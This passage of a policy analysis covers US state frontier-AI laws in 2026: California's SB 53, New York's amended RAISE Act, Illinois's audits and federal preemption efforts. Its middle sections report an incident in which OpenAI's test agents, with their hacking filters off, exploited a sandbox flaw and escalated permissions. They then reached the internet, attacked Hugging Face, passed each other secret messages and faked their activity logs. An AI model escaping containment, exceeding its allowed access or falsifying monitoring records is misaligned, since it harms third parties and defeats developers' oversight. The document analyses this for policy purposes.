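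New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year through a "chapter amendment". The RAISE Act's chapter amendment repealed the whole June text and replaced it. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

| Provision | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | SB 53 |
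|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as New York in 2026 |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident | Same as New York in 2026 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
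| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Who receives reports | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules | Cal OES, which has no similar power |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, with a fee | No |

The most important provision the amendments removed was the ban on risky deployment. Under the June text, the state could have challenged a release even if the company had published every required document and followed its own protocol, which it cannot do under the amended act. The amendments also cut the fines sharply. Three violations could have cost a developer $70 million under the June text, compared with $7 million under the amended act and $3 million under SB 53.

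New York also dropped a rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The June text treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million, even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the amended act, a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations is not covered, as in California.

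A few of the changes broadened the act. It now covers risks to more than 50 people instead of 100. The June text also counted a harm only if it was a likely result of what the developer did and the developer had played a substantial part in causing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York removed both conditions. This matters less than it would have in the June text, because a catastrophic risk no longer stops a company from deploying a model and now mainly determines what the company must assess and write about.

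### What New York added to SB 53

City & State New York doesn't list what the legislators won back, but it was most likely the provisions that SB 53 lacks. In the amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't wait for its own investigation to end, as it might try to do under SB 53. New York will learn of incidents sooner, but only of the same small set of events, because it copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

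The power to write rules may matter more. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to Cooley, while California would need a new statute for most changes. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that agencies need narrow rule-making powers like these because nobody can know in advance which incidents will be worth reporting. The department already supervises cybersecurity in the financial sector, so it has some experience with incident reports.

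Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew it at least every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. This is closer to a register than a licence, because filing does not depend on whether the model is safe. The office must publish a list of the companies that file, and California has no equivalent public list.

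Unlike SB 53, New York's amended act has no section protecting whistleblowers. It also exempts universities' academic research. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit SB 53 does not include. This limit should help New York if a company objects that the state is regulating conduct elsewhere.

New York's legislature, like California's, passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and Governor Hochul, a Democrat like Newsom, insisted on disclosure instead. This suggests that California's outcome was not due only to Newsom's personality or Silicon Valley's influence in its home state. But New York is not an independent test, because Hochul had SB 53 as an example, and once California had enacted it, companies could ask her for the same terms. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes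 that matching laws have a practical appeal because they are easier to follow together.

### Illinois's audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Like New York's law, it copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Unlike the California and New York laws, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot explain this, because Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, ten days after Pritzker signed the bill.

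A more plausible reason is that SB 53 had made an audit requirement easier to add. In 2025, California's legislators were asking companies to accept binding frameworks, incident reports and audits all at once, when auditors had hardly any settled standards to apply. By mid-2026, large developers already had to publish frameworks in California and follow them. An auditor could at least compare a company's conduct with its published promises, and Illinois was adding one duty to others that were already familiar. This is an inference from the order of the laws, and it would not explain why New York left audits out in March.

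The Assembly privacy committee recorded no argument against audits, so the case against them in California was also weaker than their removal might suggest. A provision dropped during negotiations in one state can easily pass in another, where the governor and the concessions under discussion are different. California itself took up audits again later in 2026.

Opinion in Washington was also moving toward audits. On 4 June, two members of Congress released a draft bill that would require them every six months. The draft probably came too late to affect the vote in Illinois, where legislators normally finish their session by the end of May. But by the time Pritzker had to decide, opponents could hardly call a yearly audit one state's eccentric idea.

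The Illinois law will have effects well beyond Illinois. It covers mostly the same companies as SB 53, and a developer does not have separate safety teams for each state. An auditor who checks whether OpenAI tested a model properly will also be checking the tests that protect Californians. Californians may learn little from the audits, however. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about in-house models, and they worry that useful findings will remain "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

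### How the White House helped stop a bill in Utah

Utah's HB 286 came from Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia, who had worked in sales at Google. It used SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, put the heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and set a 15-day deadline for incident reports. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. Its main new requirement was a child protection plan for popular chatbots.

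On 12 February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of the Utah Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had no dissenting votes in a House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it probably worked because Republicans run Utah's legislature and were reluctant to defy a Republican president. Such reluctance was never much of a factor in California or New York.

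Fiefia won the Republican primary in June despite the bill, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, though the result may have had little to do with AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

### The moratorium and the executive order, 2025

The federal campaign against state AI laws began in Congress in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into the reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Wiener announced his expanded SB 53 eight days later. If the moratorium had survived, it would have put a new California law on frontier models in doubt.

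The moratorium covered state AI laws in general, so a senator could oppose it out of concern about deepfakes or children's safety without having any view on SB 53. The vote therefore does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate frontier developers.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also be ineligible for some funds from BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. These are the funds left after a state has paid to build the networks.

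The order cannot repeal or suspend a state statute, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued within days. The task force has to persuade a judge on a legal ground that existed before the order, such as a conflict with a federal statute or an undue burden on interstate commerce. The funding threat doesn't require a judge, but a state could dispute whether a president may attach a new condition to money Congress has already approved. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, so she evidently did not think the order prohibited it.

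The main legal fight was over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on giving people notice. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but a state unsure of winning may prefer to amend its law, which gives the federal government much of what it wanted without a judgment.

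SB 53 would be a harder target. It mostly requires companies to publish facts about their own practices and keep their word, and no federal statute requires frontier developers to do otherwise. The federal government's best argument would probably be about interstate commerce, since SB 53 is not limited to models developed or used in California. Companies could add a free-speech claim against compulsory publication, which the governor's working group had anticipated when it advised lawmakers to keep compulsory disclosures factual. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long guide to how California should implement SB 53, written on the assumption that the law will remain in force.

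In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The theory would be hard to apply to SB 53 in any case, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the commission itself punishes deception.

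### The bills in Congress, 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most developed response on 4 June, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have undergone an audit twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state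 laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze. They feared that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge many other kinds of state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan followed on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, closely follows SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the much-criticised condition that the theft of a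 model's weights or the loss of control over a model must hurt someone to count.

Section 9(b) of the July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as the Illinois audits. California could have argued that obligations in force since January 2026 were not "new," and companies could have answered that the clause was meant to create a single set of rules. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas and might have survived either way.

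Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law does. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

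| Federal measure | Effect on state laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Would have barred state AI laws | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits, and the loss of some broadband money | Signed, but cannot repeal a state law |
| White House framework | Asks Congress for a single national standard | No statute has followed |
| FTC policy statement | Would treat conflicting state laws as preempted | A proposal |
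| Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | A discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | July text bars new state duties in three areas; November outline keeps stronger state laws | Not enacted; full text of the rewrite unpublished |

Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in early January, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers. Passing it will be difficult even with Democratic majorities. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. A bill that leaves strong state laws in place would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

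### A template, or a gap that Congress has left

The disclosure laws may have lasted because companies can accept them as a national template, or only because Congress has not replaced them.

The spread of SB 53's wording suggests that the law served as a template. New York and Illinois both borrowed from it, Fiefia used its thresholds in a Republican state, and Obernolte used its incident categories in a bill that would have displaced SB 53 itself. Companies that already follow SB 53 will find most of the RAISE Act familiar. This overlap also weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But very few of those bills concerned frontier models, and about $561 billion of the estimate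 is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes.

The White House still opposed Fiefia's bill, even though it resembled SB 53, and the trade association still wants one national standard. A company can reasonably favor SB 53 over SB 1047 and still prefer a single federal law to either. The association's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a consistent approach.

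The second explanation is right about the statutes themselves. Congress can displace them whenever it can agree on a bill, and Section 9(b) shows that a few lines could be enough. Even the states' allies might let the federal government take over regulation of catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association proposes federal oversight of national and international risks, while states regulate how people use AI. Fiefia told the December panel much the same. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is the clearest example of a national risk, so SB 53 would be among the first state laws displaced under that division.

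In 2025 the Senate voted against blocking state AI laws, which the claim that "Congress has not acted" leaves out. The claim also wrongly implies that a state law's duties would disappear if the law were overridden. The FRONTIER Act would have kept the requirements for frameworks and incident reports, applied them nationwide and added audits. If Congress had passed the July text, California would have lost much of its authority over frontier developers, and the developers would have had more requirements to meet.

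The template explanation therefore better explains why disclosure keeps reappearing, including in bills by people who want to end state regulation. Congress's inaction explains why the duties still come from California and New York. Trahan's proposed federal minimum would change that only in part, and much would depend on who decides whether a state law is more protective. The July bill counted the theft of model weights as an incident even without an injury, so if she keeps that wording, it would presumably override SB 53's narrower definition. California's whistleblower rules might remain in force, and a court could have to compare the two laws clause by clause.

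## SB 53 in force and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident to them.

### The frameworks

Most of the companies concerned already had a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The law could therefore do more to change the legal status of these policies than to increase their number.

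Some companies wrote new frameworks for SB 53. Anthropic published one shortly before the law took effect, separate from its older safety policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains in use, partly for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

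This division is convenient for a company that answers to several regulators, but it affects what California can enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own frontier AI framework. If OpenAI promises a safeguard only in the Preparedness Framework, California probably can't fine the company for leaving the safeguard out, although it could still fine the company for lying about it.

Parts of OpenAI's new framework are fairly specific. It sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives help comparable to public resources or known methods of attack, while one kind of Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Other parts are vague, as critics of SB 53 had expected of companies' frameworks. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't put a figure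 on "acceptable", so the Attorney General would find it hard to prove a breach. OpenAI also says that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which commits it to nothing, and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

Outside reviewers have mostly graded the companies' general safety rather than their compliance with SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes them and explains why it made them.

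xAI, which had become SpaceXAI by the summer, faces a more basic complaint. After it released Grok 4.5 in July, a watchdog group called the Midas Project argued that it may have broken California law by not publishing transparency documents, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports. On Epoch AI's estimate the earlier Grok 4 was already well above the law's threshold, so Grok 4.5 probably exceeds it too. If the Midas Project is right, this would be a simpler case than any of those against OpenAI, since a court could decide it largely by checking whether the documents exist.

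### What the state receives

SB 53 required Cal OES to set up one channel for reporting critical safety incidents and another for large frontier developers to submit confidential summaries about in-house use (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

SB 53 doesn't specify what such a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on the specifics and proposed four kinds of information: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards are in place and how the company governs its use. Reporting on all four would give Cal OES a reasonable picture, but a company might also comply by sending a short paragraph, and the public couldn't tell which it had done.

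Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which wants stronger federal rules, also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The group's prediction has held up well, since a watchdog group and journalists raised the main public allegations of 2026. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

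### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February. According to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and applied the classification as a precaution.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model classified as having high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint and the company's reply.

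OpenAI said its critics had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the system card. Its tests had not found such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

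The Midas Project answered that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI was also less cautious about the model's autonomy than about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It assumed that the model was highly capable at cyberattacks and that it lacked long-range autonomy, although it couldn't establish either. It may have had better evidence on autonomy, but under a cautious reading of its own framework, it would have treated the two uncertainties alike.

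Still, the legal stakes were smaller than they sound. SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the sentence on the day of the release and publish the new wording, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. OpenAI could then have released the same model with the same safeguards, and the complaint would have had little basis. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Nolan writes that the fines could run into millions of dollars, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to count several violations in one release.

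The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project made further allegations, this time about the framework OpenAI had published in May. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune story, says the group found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law. It had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no separate category for loss of control.

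The May framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI says in it that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It also hasn't defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risk categories. The missing assessment of loss of control, a risk that OpenAI's agents had just brought into the news, is harder to explain. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates that risk under the framework and documents the results in its transparency reports. If OpenAI released Astra without doing so, it broke a promise it had made four months earlier.

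### How the agents got out

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. According to OpenAI's account, reported by KQED, they exploited it, gave themselves wider permissions and moved from machine to machine through the company's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

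Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

METR and Redwood Research later investigated and found a larger operation. About 1,200 agents had found a message board and used it to leave each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

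### Was it a critical safety incident?

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, tested the event against SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. They ruled out three quickly because nobody had died or suffered an injury and the financial damage was limited:

- **Theft or tampering.** The agents stole credentials. Even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, nobody was hurt.
- **A catastrophe.** The harm came nowhere near the law's thresholds for deaths or damage.
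- **Loss of control.** An ordinary reader would probably describe the event this way, but the statute again requires that someone be hurt.

Dangerous deception does not require an injury, but an event must meet several conditions to qualify. A model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July it was uncertain whether the agents had done this. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might only have used every available means to finish the task, since nothing public showed that they had tried to hide. The discovery of the faked logs considerably strengthens the case for deception, because falsifying the records a developer uses to monitor a model is a very clear example of it.

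The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the words better. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to find out whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company.

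Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Better autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a break-in with no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. There is still a decent argument that the condition was met, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and in July both happened at once. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Those statements could make it harder for OpenAI to argue in court that the attack showed no material increase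 in risk.

Cal OES took the narrower view. At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow was probably right on the facts then available, but his opinion would not bind a court, and the findings that investigators published in late August suggest that OpenAI may have had a duty to report. Newsom evidently didn't want to rely on that argument, since in September he asked experts to consider adding events like this one to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

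By 21 July, OpenAI had published more about the incident on its website than SB 53 requires in a report, so the state would have learned little from one. If OpenAI discovered its role that day, it would have had until 5 August to file.

The narrow definition matters more for incidents that a company would rather not disclose. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company had not disclosed the incident. Anthropic and Meta also revealed cases in which their models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Mission Local writes that SB 53 covered none of these. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to any containment failures, and that other developers' silence didn't mean they had none.

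### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

Even if OpenAI had nothing to report, it still had to comply with its own framework, which by July was the May document. OpenAI applies that framework to models it has released and "in some cases" to in-house models, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July attack fits that description well, so the framework probably applied at least in part.

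OpenAI says there that it runs models in sandboxes and restricts their outgoing connections by default. It did both, and the sandbox failed. Promising to use a sandbox does not commit OpenAI to preventing every escape, so the failure would be weak grounds for a fine.

OpenAI also says it continuously monitors its computing environments and investigates potential safety incidents "as appropriate". The facts look worse for the company here. Hugging Face noticed and ended the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour in May and carried on testing. Calvin told Mission Local that the company had apparently continued "business as usual" despite these red flags. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI neither monitored nor investigated as promised. OpenAI could answer that it did both and missed something, and the words "as appropriate" would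 help it. A court would need the facts that METR and Redwood had agreed not to look into in order to decide between these arguments.

Fortune (2026) reported that soon after the attack, outside experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. They thought the models might already have passed the company's internal red lines. The February complaint had concerned the same safeguards, which OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework. In February the Midas Project could treat that policy as binding under SB 53. But by July OpenAI had named another document as its legal framework, and the state would have to show that the newer document contained the same promise.

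The duty to report on in-house use is weaker still, since it covers only assessments that a developer has made. OpenAI could also argue that a test is not "use" at all. If OpenAI did assess the unreleased model before the test, Cal OES might have received a summary, though perhaps months later. A summary of the kind Charnock and colleagues recommend would have shown Cal OES that OpenAI was running its most capable model with the hacking filters off. SB 53 doesn't require that much detail, and Cal OES couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop.

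When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he accused it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. Those claims rest on general laws that long predate SB 53, and he may have found them easier to apply than a framework with so many qualifications.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in saying so. The claim is also vague, because SB 1047 contained several duties that would have applied to the attack in different ways.

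If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, most of it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. The models involved very probably exceeded its thresholds, though OpenAI has not published the figures. The table is based on the assumptions that the models exceeded the thresholds and that the law would have survived nearly two years without a successful lawsuit or an amendment.

| Duty under SB 1047 | Would it have applied in July 2026? | What it could have changed |
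|---|---|---|
| Incident report within 72 hours | Probably | The Attorney General learns of the event, and perhaps of earlier ones |
| Safety protocol | Yes | The state can challenge weak precautions as lacking reasonable care |
| Tests and safeguards before use | Not to a model that the developer was only evaluating | Little for the unreleased model |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | A faster end to the attack, if somebody at OpenAI noticed it |
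| Yearly audit | Yes, but the first might not have taken place by July | An outside inquiry with full access |
| Percentage fines | Yes, if a violation led to theft, damage or imminent danger | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation |

Wiener's claim about reporting is well supported. SB 1047's list of incidents included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, and the attack involved both. The bill also required that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, though it did not require injury or deception. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed an existing danger, but that argument seems weak because several hundred agents with no hacking filters had reached the open internet.

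SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference to the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI first understood its role on 21 July, it would have had to report by 24 July, three days after it disclosed that role publicly. The deadline might have mattered more for earlier events, because the 72 hours could start before a developer was certain what had happened. OpenAI might have had to report the German hijacking in May, and perhaps the irregular behaviour it noticed that month, several weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Under SB 53, it did not have to report either event unless it involved dangerous deception.

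### Reporting an attack and preventing one

Whether SB 1047 would have prevented anything is much less certain. Calvin, who worked on the bill for one of its sponsors, told Mission Local that it would have required companies to take additional measures and "prevent these sort of loss-of-control incidents". But the bill's most direct safeguards were a duty to test and safeguard a model before use and a ban on unreasonably risky use. Both made an exception for evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its unreleased model when the model escaped.

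The general duty of reasonable care would still have applied to OpenAI's safety protocol. A careful company that switches off a model's hacking filters might cut every outside connection, including the one to the software service. But a court would have compared OpenAI's protocol with those of similar developers, and Anthropic and Meta had also let their models get into other people's systems. OpenAI could have argued that its precautions were normal for the industry, and it might well have been right.

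A shutdown capability is of little use to a company that doesn't know it has something to shut down. OpenAI ran the agents in its own research network and could presumably have stopped them at any moment, but Hugging Face was the one that noticed them.

SB 1047's audit requirement would have been more likely to help. An auditor in early 2026 might have looked at the test environment and asked about its one open connection. But the bill required only one audit a year from 1 January 2026, so OpenAI could have scheduled its first for the autumn, and the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 2027. An audit would have been most useful after the attack, because SB 1047's auditors would have had full access, whereas METR and Redwood saw what OpenAI chose to show them.

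An early report might also have helped if someone had acted on it. In May the Attorney General could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about agents that ignored their limits, and the company might have tightened its tests. But the August 2024 amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division, the one office that would have had the job of reading developers' filings, so a report of odd behaviour in a test could easily have gone unread until July.

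SB 1047 would probably have given the state more information, sooner, and led to a much better investigation afterwards. It might have prevented the attack, but nothing in the bill made that likely. A former OpenAI employee made the more modest claim to Mission Local that it "would have sped up state AI policy by about two years". That seems right for audits, since the state would at least have had a date for its auditing rules.

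### What the opponents say now

Lofgren and Khanna stand by their opposition to SB 1047. Most of the other members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto it declined to comment to Mission Local or did not reply. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate frontier models. He has called for an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he described as "the exact issue that caused" the incident.

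The attack doesn't refute his argument, since judging whether a sandbox was secure takes technical staff. But Congress has still not created an agency with that power.

The members had also called the risks hypothetical, and Wiener says that events have proved the critics wrong. He is right on one point, because in 2024 nobody could name a case in which a frontier model had escaped its developer's control and attacked an outside company, and by the autumn of 2026 there were several. But the Hugging Face attack did not cause critical harm, since it killed nobody and did far less than $500 million in damage. Someone who thought in 2024 that catastrophes were too remote to justify audits and a duty of care could still think so, though with less confidence.

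A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the question about the SB 1047 veto ignored SB 53, which the governor had signed and which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The office did not defend the veto on its merits. Wiener had spoken more favorably of SB 53 in July, when he told KQED he still thought it was strong. By September he regarded the veto as a mistake.

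### The choices in implementation

Ziosi and twelve co-authors take a more patient view of the law in *Trust but Verify*, the guide the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November. They describe SB 53 as a critical first step meant to generate evidence for later policies. Several of them had worked on the governor's expert report, so they are to some extent assessing their own idea. One has since joined Anthropic and another Cal OES.

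They argue that three choices California makes now will shape how it manages these risks for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. Events in 2026 had already made each choice a practical problem. Nobody outside SpaceXAI could confirm whether Grok 4.5 was above the threshold. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. Cal OES had to decide whether a few hundred agents attacking another company counted as an incident.

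Ziosi and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach lets government bodies check what companies say about their risks. This is generous to SB 53, because the Legislature removed the audits and gave Cal OES no power to demand more information. However, Ziosi and colleagues add that California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that carry out AI research without people. That research would happen inside companies, where SB 53 gives the state the least information.

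Cal OES can settle some of this itself, such as how its staff read and rank incoming reports. Only a new statute could widen the definition of a critical safety incident or require a more detailed framework. In 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature its first annual summary of incident reports. If developers read the definition as Cal OES did in August, the summary could be very short.

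## The return of audits and shutdown powers, August to December 2026

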